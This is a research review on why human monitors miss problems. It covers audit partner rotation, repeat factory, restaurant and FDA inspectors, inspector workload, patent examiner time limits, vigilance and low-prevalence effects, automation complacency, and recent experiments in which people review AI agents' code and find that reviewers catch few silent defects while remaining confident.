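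Gipper and his colleagues found much less benefit from mandatory partner rotation in the United States. They used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 clients of six large audit firms from 2008 to 2014, with about 2,400 rotations. They compared each company with itself in different years of a partner's five-year term. Accruals, restated accounts and faults that PCAOB inspectors found in the audit did not change detectably over the term. The sample was large enough to reveal a change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a company's total assets per year.

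Companies did, however, announce more restatements in the two years after a rotation, as you would expect if new partners were finding old errors. The other measures did not support the idea that new partners notice what their predecessors missed.

The analysis may also explain why earlier studies disagreed. In a simple version of it, one common measure of accruals improved over a partner's term, which would suggest that partners get better with experience. The improvement disappeared once Gipper and colleagues controlled for more differences between the companies and their audits.

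A second American study, *Mandatory Audit Partner Rotations and Audit Quality in the United States* (Kuang, Li and colleagues, 2020), examined rotations that companies had disclosed in their filings. It also found no evidence that rotation materially improved audits. Its only statistically significant evidence suggested that published accounts were more likely to contain a material misstatement after a rotation, particularly if the company had not been with its audit firm for long.

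### Why the results differ

The Chinese researchers counted errors that auditors corrected before publication, while the American researchers mostly relied on signs of errors that remained after publication. This difference in measures cannot fully explain why the results conflict. If departing American partners had also corrected errors in their clients' accounts, fewer of the accounts from their final year should have needed restating, unless the corrections were too small to matter.

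American firms also work hard to smooth handovers. At large clients, total partner hours rise in the last year of the old partner's term, which suggests that the new partner "shadows" the old one before taking over. Any fresh look may therefore begin before the official rotation. At smaller clients, the new partner instead works extra hours in her first year. If quality holds steady after a rotation, this effort may have made up for her lack of knowledge, in which case the rotation still added work. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, the published version of the American study, adds that the transition seems more disruptive when several members of the audit team are new to a client at once.

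Strict enforcement in the United States may matter even more. Partners there face PCAOB inspections and the threat of lawsuits, which could keep them careful throughout a five-year term. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may also be too short for a serious decline. Because the rules removed every partner by then, their data can't show what would happen after ten or fifteen years with the same client.

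Time records show that lead partners spent fewer hours on a client in their fourth and fifth years, and the whole team's hours declined over the term, while fees rose. The partners may simply have learned to do the same work faster. There is also weak evidence that audit quality fell. When the researchers counted only major faults that audit firms had found in their own inspections, the chance of one rose by about 0.8 percentage points with each year of tenure (p = 0.09), against an average of about 9%. With so many measures, one result like this could easily arise by chance.

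Some decline could also go unseen because firms remove partners whose audits go badly. About 38% of the partner rotations came before the five-year limit. When a partner left early without an evident reason such as retirement or promotion, the preceding year had more restatements and more serious PCAOB findings than usual. If weak partners tend to leave before their fourth or fifth year, the partners who remain will make long tenure look safer than it is.

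In an experiment by Winn (2014), *Partner Rotation and PCAOB Inspections*, experienced auditors reduced their effort in the year before a mandatory rotation and increased it when the risk of a PCAOB inspection was high. When they faced both, the net change was close to zero. These results support the idea that inspections help keep American partners careful.

Winn's result fits less well with the explanation given for the Chinese results, that a departing partner works harder because her successor will see her work. Expecting a rotation made partners spend less time on activities likely to improve the audit and more on documentation. It had no detectable effect on the size of the adjustments they proposed. If Winn's participants were worried about a successor's opinion, they seem to have responded by tidying their own files rather than correcting the client's accounts.

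Replacing the whole audit firm is a more drastic change. In the American data, new firms were more likely in their first year to report serious weaknesses in the client's internal controls, but the PCAOB was also more likely to find fault with their audits. A new firm may notice problems that the old one had come to accept, yet still do worse work overall because it doesn't know the company. Troubled companies are also more likely to change auditors, which could explain part of both results.

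### Rotation in the laboratory

Bowlin, Hobson and Piercey argue in *Surprising Effects of Mandatory Auditor Rotation on Audit Quality* that records of real audits are a poor guide to whether long relationships make auditors less skeptical. Auditors tend to drop their most aggressive clients, and aggressive companies tend to look for a more lenient auditor, so the relationships that last are likely to involve more honest companies, whatever the auditor does.

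They avoided this problem with a game that participants played in anonymous pairs over a computer network. One player acted as a manager, who chose aggressive or conservative reporting and could make non-binding claims about that choice. The other acted as an auditor, who decided whether to believe the claims and whether to do a cheap or an expensive audit. The cheap audit was the auditor's best choice if the manager reported conservatively and her worst if he didn't. Aggressive reporting paid off for the manager only if the auditor chose the cheap audit. The instructions used neutral terms, so the players did not know that the game was about auditing.

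Some auditors stayed with the same manager while others rotated. Among auditors who assessed how likely the manager's claims were to be true, those in long relationships became too trusting, and rotation helped. When auditors assessed the risk that the claims were false, the rotating auditors trusted too much instead.

The researchers' explanation is that familiarity makes an auditor more confident in judging her client, so she can find more support for whichever possibility she has in mind, whether that is honesty or dishonesty. Rotation takes that advantage away, so a firm that already trains its auditors in presumptive doubt could make them less careful by rotating them. Bowlin and colleagues suggest that asking auditors to focus on possible dishonesty may be cheaper than mandatory rotation.

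The game isolates trust from almost everything else that rotation changes. The players had no complicated business to learn, and no colleague inherited their files, so the experiment can't test the harm from lost knowledge or the peer review that might explain the Chinese results. The full paper, *The Effects of Auditor Rotation, Professional Skepticism, and Interactions with Managers*, appeared in 2015, and its journal published a one-page correction in 2024, so readers who want the exact figures will need both.

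### Inspectors who return to the same site

Factory and restaurant inspectors usually spend hours or days at a site, and often have some choice about which faults to write up. Several studies have found that they cite fewer violations at sites they have inspected before.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. The auditors worked for a company that checks whether suppliers follow the labor standards of the brands they supply, such as rules on child labor and fire exits. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before cited 4% fewer violations, or about 6.2 instead of 6.5. The comparison accounted for factories tending to improve from one audit to the next. Managers at the auditing company said they assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so they probably weren't sending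 familiar auditors to the better factories.

The familiarity effect was small compared with some others. Teams cited 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid for the audit than when the brand did, which is consistent with the evidence from Gujarat. A team whose best-trained member had taken seven more of the company's courses cited about one more violation per audit, but graduate education had no detectable effect.

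Restaurant inspections show a larger difference. Ibanez and Toffel (2017) estimate in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* that returning food inspectors cited 11% fewer violations than inspectors who were new to the establishment. In Jin and Lee (2014), *A Tale of Repetition*, Florida inspectors who were new to a restaurant reported 27% more violations, but this figure comes from raw data and may partly reflect differences between restaurants.

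These counts can't show whether the missing violations mattered. A returning inspector may leave a factory's odd-looking wiring out of her report because she knows it is safe, which is good judgment. To find out whether familiarity does harm, researchers need to know what happened after the inspection.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, linked US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of medical device plants to later recalls. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) summarizes the results, which cover 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls over seven years. An investigator's findings predicted a plant's future recalls well on her first visit, but much less well when she returned. The risk of a future recall was also 21% higher after her second visit and 57% higher after her third. The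 57% figure is based on much less data, since only 171 of the inspections were third visits, compared with 1,285 second visits.

The researchers checked whether the FDA might have produced this pattern by sending the same investigators back to plants it was already worried about. A plant's recent recalls and previous inspection result did not predict how much experience its investigator had there. Plants that made certain high-risk devices did get the same investigator more often, but the main analysis controlled for the type of device. The pattern also remained when the researchers controlled for lasting differences between investigators.

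The harm seems to come from consecutive visits. Each time an investigator returned to a plant that no one else had inspected since her last visit, the recall risk was about 22% higher. When a colleague had inspected the plant in between, the risk was about 40% lower. Knowing a plant may therefore help an investigator, as long as someone else inspects it between her visits. The 40% estimate is less certain because it is based on only 423 inspections.

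Siemsen suggests that a plant may relax its standards when its managers and a returning investigator know each other. The investigators may also have missed more problems. They were about as likely to impose official action, the most serious outcome, on repeat visits as on first visits. If standards had slipped and the investigators had stayed as alert, official action should have become more common.

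The researchers estimate that rotating investigators could prevent about 100 recalls a year, or 20%, for $800,000 in extra travel. That would be cheap, but the estimate assumes the link between repeat visits and recalls is causal. Nobody has yet tested that assumption by assigning investigators to plants at random.

These results look less favorable to long relationships than the American research on audit partners does. One reason may be that a large company is harder to understand than a restaurant, so an auditor gains more from knowing it. Partners also lead a team and have a second partner who reviews the work, whereas a food inspector usually works alone.

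### Later in the day and after a bad inspection

Ibanez and Toffel also used their restaurant data to study how inspectors' strictness changes within a day. The data covered 12,017 inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska, one Illinois county and one New Jersey county. They compared the same inspector's visits to the same establishment to separate the effect of an inspector's schedule from her personal strictness and the usual state of the kitchen.

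Inspectors cited about 3% fewer violations for each inspection they had already done that day, or about 9% fewer by the fourth. The average inspection produced only 2.4 violations, so this amounts to one missed violation in every four or five fourth inspections of the day. Inspectors cited a further 5% fewer when an inspection was likely to run past their usual finishing time. The first effect looks like tiredness, while the second could come from hurrying to get home.

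Establishments with more violations at their previous inspection were inspected very slightly later in the day and were more likely to fall at the end of a shift, so the records don't suggest that inspectors left the easier kitchens until last. Inspectors also said that conditions often get worse as more customers arrive, which is evidence against kitchens getting cleaner as the day goes on.

Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors, who need evidence to justify each citation, report only real violations. A lower count would then mean that inspectors missed more violations, not that they raised fewer false alarms. Ibanez and Toffel support this assumption with interviews, but they had no independent check of conditions in the kitchens.

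Poor results at one establishment made inspectors stricter at the next. Each violation they found at one raised the number they cited at the next by about 1.5%. They also cited 8% more violations after visiting a place that had clearly deteriorated since its previous inspection, while a clear improvement had no detectable effect. One establishment's condition doesn't affect the next one's, so the inspectors must have been looking harder or giving less benefit of the doubt.

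The published version, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), measures an inspector's workload by the time she has already spent on inspections that day, and again finds that inspectors cite fewer violations as their workload rises. It estimates that inspectors would detect 11% more violations if managers could remove the effects of workload and late finishes and double the effect of bad inspections. Managers can't easily double that last effect, but they can limit the number of inspections in a day or schedule the riskiest sites first.

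### Deadlines and time allowances

In short experiments, time pressure had mixed effects on auditors. In records of real work, its effects look more consistently harmful, perhaps because the pressure lasts longer and people can't choose an easier task.

The SEC shortened the deadline for many companies' annual reports in two steps during the 2000s. Lambert, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Audit time pressure and earnings quality*, found that the quality of reported earnings fell, which they interpret as a sign of worse audits. The decline occurred only at companies where the new rules reduced the time between the end of the financial year and the audit report, whereas a general decline in accounting standards would also have affected companies whose auditors were already fast enough. Earnings quality fell more at the smaller companies subject to the new deadlines, and more after the first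 change than after the second.

The shorter deadlines also affected clients that were exempt from them. *Unexpected Consequences* examines exempt companies that shared auditors with companies subject to the deadlines. The rules came at about the same time as new requirements on internal controls, which added to the auditors' work. Auditors with too few staff had to prioritize some clients, and the exempt companies suffered.

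Lambert and colleagues also surveyed 32 retired audit partners, who said that time pressure made it harder to obtain and evaluate complex valuations, such as those for pensions and derivatives, and to settle proposed adjustments with the client. These tasks require judgment, and rushed auditors did worse on such tasks in several experiments. Retired partners have less reason than working auditors to protect their firms, but they may remember old deadlines as worse than they were.

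The largest body of evidence on time limits comes from patent examiners. Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, studied more than a million US applications and about 9,000 examiners. An examiner has to search earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. The law presumes that an application is valid, so she must grant the patent unless she can explain why she shouldn't, even if she has run out of time to look for reasons.

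The US Patent Office gives examiners less time per application with each promotion, on the assumption that they have become faster. The table shows the hours allowed in two technical fields, and how much more often the same examiner granted patents at higher grades than at GS-7. The last column adjusts for years of experience.

| Grade | Hours, artificial intelligence | Hours, compound tools | Rise in grant rate (percentage points) | Rise, allowing for experience |
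|---|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | 19.7 | – | – |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 17.3 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 15.3 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 13.8 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 12.0 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign some decisions alone | 25.3 | 11.0 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14 | 23.4 | 10.2 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so senior examiners were not getting better inventions. After promotion, examiners also searched less and made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take the most time because the examiner must combine several earlier documents. The extra patents were probably worse than average. Some owners also applied in Europe and Japan, where examiners apply similar rules with more resources. Among their inventions, those that American examiners approved after a promotion succeeded abroad less often.

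Reduced supervision may contribute to the rise in grant rates after the last two promotions in the table, but rates also rose after the earlier ones, where supervision stayed the same. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Comments on Examination Time Goals*, offer evidence against another possible cause, growing complacency. An examiner's grant rate fell the longer she stayed at one grade and rose again when a promotion cut her time. Experience seems to have made examiners better at finding reasons to reject, as long as they had time to look. Frakes and Wasserman warn that the effects of experience and promotion are hard to separate, especially at the lower grades, where examiners move up quickly.

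In a 2010 report for the Patent Office, which Frakes and Wasserman quote, examiners complained about the time limits. One said there was "not enough time to do a proper job". Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the office would issue 40,000 fewer patents a year if every examiner had as much time as those at GS-7. The office would also need more money or have to process fewer applications. The researchers urged it to test longer allowances in a controlled experiment before changing its policy completely.

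## Laboratory studies of people who monitor machines

Unlike food inspectors and patent examiners, who regularly find something wrong, a person who monitors a reliable machine can go for hours without finding anything and must still notice when it fails. Psychologists have studied this kind of monitoring since the Second World War, mostly with simulated instruments and X-rays. Their experiments can separate the effects of time spent monitoring, the rarity of problems and competing tasks, which is hard to do with records of real inspections.

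### Mackworth's clock test

During World War II, British radar operators on patrol aircraft watched their screens for blips that could be German submarines. They missed more blips as a flight went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to stay alert. The Royal Air Force asked for research into the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Academies book about tank crews and similar teams.

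The psychologist Norman Mackworth built a clock face with a pointer that jumped forward about once a second. Volunteers watched it for two hours and had to report each double jump, which came at irregular intervals. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Psychologists call such a decline the vigilance decrement. In later experiments with many other tasks, at least half of the eventual loss came within the first 15 minutes.

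Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that Mackworth found a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Newer work supports the finding on feedback. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports that people's sensitivity dropped much less during an 18-minute task with feedback (a standardized effect of 0.40) than without it (1.09).

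Psychologists still disagree about whether people lose sensitivity during a watch or only adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. In 1963, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory published a study in which the criterion became stricter while sensitivity held steady, but a study published the same year by Jane Mackworth and a colleague found that sensitivity fell. By the late 1970s, most of the evidence favored Broadbent and Gregory. Then a 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues of 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies found that sensitivity fell in the great majority of conditions, with an average effect size of 0.71.

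Some of that drop may come from the way researchers calculate sensitivity. People in these tasks raise very few false alarms, so when they become stricter, their catch rate falls but their false-alarm rate can barely fall, and their calculated sensitivity drops. Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, the stream included lures, the names of animals without four legs, which tempted people into false alarms. When the researchers compared responses to the targets with responses to the lures, people still became stricter over time, but their sensitivity did not fall.

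A person may also stop looking for a while and report nothing, right or wrong. Her scores then look as if she had both adopted a stricter criterion and lost sensitivity. When researchers reanalyzed one large data set with a method that allows for such lapses, the evidence for lost sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses are artifacts but think dismissing them all would be a mistake. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still describe the cause of the decrement as a central unsolved problem.

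Part of the decline may be learning. People start a watch expecting more signals than there are, and they report signals less often as they learn the actual rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supports this explanation. If it is right, some of the decline is a reasonable adjustment rather than a failure of attention, but this doesn't easily explain why a telephone call would help.

People detect signals less accurately and more slowly when events, including harmless ones, arrive faster, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. A reviewer who receives twice as many approval requests an hour might therefore catch a smaller share of the bad ones, even if the agent is just as reliable as before.

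### When targets are rare

A double jump on Mackworth's clock was over in a moment. An airport screener can look at an X-ray of a bag until she decides, but she may still miss a weapon if weapons are rare enough. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search simulated baggage images for targets. When they cut the share of images with a target from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Real targets can be even rarer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* gives the incidence of breast cancer in Australia as about 0.115%.

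The low-prevalence effect has held up well. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with rare targets and one where about half the trials had a target. Rarity made people's criterion for reporting a target stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but had no reliable effect on sensitivity. Radiologists and security officers did not differ detectably from novices.

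The true shift is probably somewhat smaller. The least precise studies reported the largest shifts, a possible sign of publication bias, and fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons had usable data. But such bias would have to be enormous to explain the whole effect.

Missing more targets can be sensible when targets are rare, but a 30% miss rate is too high if the target is a bomb.

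More than one kind of behavior could produce a stricter criterion in the statistics. The screener might examine the whole bag but demand stronger evidence before calling something a weapon, or she might stop searching sooner and never look at the corner where the weapon is. Wolfe and his colleagues proposed that people do both, with one threshold for identifying a target and another for quitting the search.

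Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, had people continuously monitor moving displays, so there was no separate search to quit early. They concluded that early quitting could not explain the misses in such displays. It could still explain misses in a baggage scan or a code review, where the reviewer decides when to stop looking.

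Habit may also contribute. Someone who has pressed the "nothing there" button hundreds of times can start pressing it before she has finished looking. In experiments, forcing people to wait before answering reduced the shift in their criterion. People who review AI output could form the same habit with an approval button.

Feedback, which helped Mackworth's volunteers, can make this problem worse. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted about one standard deviation further when people learned after every trial whether they were right. This is probably because nearly all the feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In two tasks that were more realistic, spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, rare targets led people to adopt the stricter criterion only when they received feedback. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the effect for workplaces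 where reviewers seldom learn whether they were right.

### Reliable automation and competing tasks

People in those experiments did all the looking themselves. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave part of the job to a machine. Forty people operated a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the routine missed. The routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for the others.

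After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were substantially worse at catching its failures than people using automation with variable reliability. The difference vanished when monitoring was the only task, and people then caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. They could evidently see the failures, so when they also had to steer and manage fuel, their attention must have been on those tasks.

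The constant group in this experiment also included people whose automation was consistently poor, so a good record can't fully explain complacency. Researchers still often cite the experiment as proof that reliable machines make people complacent. Perhaps people have more reason to keep checking a machine when its performance keeps changing. Moray and Inagaki's objection also applies, because a busy operator who misses a failure may still have divided her attention sensibly.

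In 2010 Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, a psychologist in Berlin, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, and used attention to connect the two. They concluded that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, and that both complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as beginners. They also concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency, and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, which affects people working alone or in teams.

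In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey report an experiment that shows the role of attention. They had 88 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid diagnosed the fault, and the students could click on tank levels, flow rates and graphs to check the diagnosis before accepting it. The students also had two side tasks. At the end, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis without warning, and 11 students followed it.

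Six of the 11 had not looked at all the readings they needed. The other five had opened every one, but four of them seemed to have taken in little or nothing. When asked immediately afterwards, these four could not report the readings that contradicted the aid, though a log of their clicks would have shown a complete check. A developer could likewise open every file in a change and take in little, which limits what her manager can learn from a record of what she opened.

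Newer evidence qualifies the claim about experts. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumor cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with AI advice. Wrong advice overturned correct first judgments at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it did make the resulting errors larger. The more experienced experts relied on the AI less, so experience may reduce automation bias without removing it, at least when the expertise concerns the task itself.

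### Letting people experience failures

Reichenbach and colleagues told all their students that the aid was imperfect and they should always cross-check it. Half the students also saw it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 20.4% of the students who had only been warned followed it, compared with 4.5% of those who had already seen it fail. In the longer, two-hour sessions, an early failure raised the share of relevant readings that students checked from 92% to 97%, with no detectable increase in the time they took.

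The researchers had expected students to become more careless as the aid's good record grew, but they found no sign of this. In the group that had never seen a failure, 6 of 22 students followed the wrong advice after five correct diagnoses, and 3 of 22 did after twenty. These numbers are too small to show that a longer record makes people safer, but they don't support the idea that each success makes people a little more complacent.

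Seeing one kind of failure in training did not prepare people for another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested 23 students on a version of the same simulation. During training, one group saw the aid fail to raise an alarm for two of ten faults, while the other group was only told that failures could happen. Both groups then worked for 100 minutes, during which the aid missed two faults and finally gave one wrong diagnosis.

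| Failure of the aid | Students who had only heard of failures | Students who had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| First missed fault | 80% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Second missed fault | 22% overlooked it | 18% overlooked it |
| Wrong diagnosis | About three-quarters followed it | About three-quarters followed it |

The training helped a great deal with the first missed alarm. By the second, the untrained group had caught up, because it had now experienced one too. But neither group was any better prepared for a wrong diagnosis. Conversely, in an earlier experiment by the same laboratory, students who had seen wrong diagnoses in training verified later ones more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely while the alarm was silent.

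People seem to learn which function of a machine to distrust, which is good calibration if the other functions are sound. But it also means a developer who has caught an agent inventing a function name may be no more alert to a missing security check. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every main function. That is feasible for an aid that raises an alarm and gives a diagnosis, but harder for a tool that can fail in ways nobody has listed.

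### Accountability and taking the task back

In a 2000 study by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people who had to account for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer problems that the automation had failed to flag and followed its wrong advice less often. Among auditors, having to justify the process worked better than having to justify the conclusion. But an auditor's judgment may have no clear right answer, whereas the instruments in the automation experiment showed the right answer.

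Another remedy is to hand the automated job back to the person occasionally. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tried this in 1996 in a flight simulation much like the earlier one. People caught few of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. Some then monitored the engines without the automation for ten minutes. When it took over again, they caught significantly more of its failures. The manual work may have helped because it was practice, or just because it was a change, as the telephone call was for Mackworth's volunteers.

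### False threats in airport X-rays

To keep screeners alert, airport security uses "threat image projection" software, which occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the screener misses it, the software notifies her. These additions also make targets less rare and let her supervisor measure what share of the false threats she catches.

Laboratory work gives some reason to expect a benefit. In several vigilance experiments, people trained with frequent signals later did better than people trained with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. Wolfe and colleagues found that a short burst of searches with frequent targets and full feedback made people more willing to report a target, and that this change lasted into the next stretch of searches, when targets were rare.

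Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, came closer to the airport method by scattering the extra targets among ordinary searches. People looked for a letter T among Ls. They missed a smaller share of the rare targets when the searches included probe trials, which contained a known target and gave feedback. The researchers then had people search for two rare letters, T and O, and varied how often each appeared in the probes. The benefit for each letter depended on how often people had seen it. Eye tracking suggested that the probes helped by drawing people's eyes toward shapes like the frequent target, not by making them inspect more items or lower their criterion for reporting a target.

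If the same holds at an airport, a screener who sees many projected guns will get better at finding guns but may improve little at finding explosives. The students on the simulated spacecraft likewise learned to guard against the particular failure they had experienced.

Inserted targets may also help less than a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* tested catch trials, which are images with a known cancer, and found that they did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

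Researchers have also tried false feedback, which is easier to arrange but harder to defend because it deceives people. Schwark and colleagues told people that they had missed targets on some searches where there was nothing to find. This made them readier to report a target, and they found more of the real ones. In a simulated breast-screening task, Kunar and colleagues told people they had missed far more cancers than they really had, which made them too ready to report cancer. A manager who used false feedback could easily make staff too skeptical.

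### Gauges, X-rays and longer documents

Reviewing a long report or a code change differs from monitoring these displays, in some ways to the reviewer's advantage. Most vigilance tasks use a signal that quickly disappears, whereas a faulty line of code stays on the screen. Broadbent concluded in 1971 that people do not become worse over time at detecting a signal that stays in view. The vigilance decrement may therefore apply more to a developer who watches an agent's actions scroll past than to one who reads a finished change. Reading a finished change is more like searching an X-ray, because the reader can look for as long as she likes and the danger is that she stops too soon.

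Other differences make her job harder. Volunteers in the laboratory know what they are looking for, such as a double jump or a letter T. The error in a legal brief could be an invented case, a wrong date or the absence of an argument the brief should have made, and she can't find a missing argument by scanning the text for it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that long texts and code often have no single correct answer to check against, and that an agent can produce intermediate steps faster than its user can review them.

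Findings from simple displays are not a safe guide to complicated ones. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. In other experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. More demanding work could make a reviewer's attention fade faster or help sustain it.

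Most experiments also leave out the other work that operators do during the day. In *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, participants only had to classify ships. The paper raises the possibility that busy operators stop keeping track of how well a machine performs and rely on their earlier opinion of it.

Real errors may also be much rarer than the ones in the laboratory. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, targets in the low-prevalence conditions mostly appeared in 2% to 5% of searches, and few researchers tested rates below 1%. The students on the simulated spacecraft experienced their second failure within two hours of the first. A reviewer of a good AI system might go weeks between failures, and a two-hour session can't show whether remembering one failure would keep her careful for that long.

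## Experiments on people who review AI output

A person who reviews an AI agent's code has to work out what could be wrong with it, whereas Mackworth's volunteers knew they were waiting for a double jump. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested people on this kind of review, using code, commands and medical advice. Reviewers accepted many errors in most of the experiments, but few experiments lasted long enough to show whether reviewers got worse over time.

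### Where code reviews fail

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks to complete with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task. For another, it wrote code that failed the automatic checks, and a comment explained the problem. Its code for the remaining task contained a silent defect, an error that passed the checks. Participants' code had to pass the checks before they could submit it, but they were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples, and ask the agent questions.

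In one task, the code had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose the error, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose it.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. The researchers used activity logs, messages to the agent and video to trace how far each review got.

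| Where the review ended | Number of reviews |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Added general checks that tested nothing in particular | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but not the real one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognize it | 5 |
| Recognized the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few participants skipped checking altogether. More than half of the failed reviews ended with general checks, such as running an existing example again or asking the agent to check its code without telling it what to look for. A manager who counted checks would think these reviewers were diligent. In five other reviews, the participant missed the defect despite having a result that exposed it, like the students on the simulated spacecraft who opened the right readings but took in little.

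Skill probably explains some of these failures. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so people apparently don't learn to check an agent's work just by delegating to it often.

The catch rate also depended heavily on the defect. Participants fixed the billing error in 9 of 12 attempts. Only 1 of 12 fixed an error in a scheduling task, where the code wrongly merged classes that ran back to back. If all six defects had been like the scheduling error, the same participants would have had a very low overall catch rate.

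Between the two rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had performed. In the second round they fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to go beyond the required checks, which they did about nine times in ten in both rounds. But they recognized the defect in 54% of reviews, up from 31%, and this improvement remained after the researchers allowed for differences between tasks. Their tests also seemed better targeted, though the evidence for that was weaker.

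One participant said that a failed task in the first round suggested there might be "a trap in the questions". Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning how the experiment worked, and office workers get no such hint. The experiment also can't rule out that practice helped, because everyone received the feedback. Some of the improvement was probably real, since fixing a particular defect takes more than general suspicion. But Dissanayake and colleagues did not report how often participants objected to correct code, so the effect on false alarms is unknown.

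### Confidence is a poor guide to detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. They gave a 4 or 5 in 34 (79%) of the 43 reviews in which they failed to fix a silent defect. A second reviewer who checked only the solutions rated 3 or lower would have seen nine of the 43 faulty ones.

Average confidence was only slightly higher when participants fixed the defect than when they didn't (4.30 against 4.12 in the first round, and 4.22 against 3.94 in the second). Learning about their failures didn't make them much more cautious either. Their average confidence on tasks with a silent defect fell from 4.17 to 4.09 between the rounds, which could be chance.

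Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found a similar problem among 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true at that point in a program, such as that a bank balance is not negative. The programmers judged correct AI-generated assertions with 74% accuracy and incorrect ones with only 49%, but they were about equally confident in both cases.

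Kaufman and Murali tested both correct and incorrect assertions, so their figures allow a rough estimate of sensitivity. If each judgment was a simple choice between right and wrong, the programmers caught 49% of incorrect assertions and wrongly flagged 26% of correct ones, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.6. An incorrect assertion would then look more suspicious than a correct one only about two times in three.

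AI advice can also raise confidence. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment on pathology experts, average confidence was 3.30 out of 5 when the experts worked alone and 3.64 when they had the AI's estimate. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more, but greater confidence in their earlier, unaided estimates was associated with slightly less reliance. A hospital that asks its doctors how sure they are should therefore ask both before and after they see the AI's answer.

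In the programming experiment, participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their confidence. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher on the task they got right. But people who usually gave themselves high ratings did not check more than other participants. A low rating from someone who usually gives high ones is therefore worth following up, but comparing ratings between reviewers could mislead.

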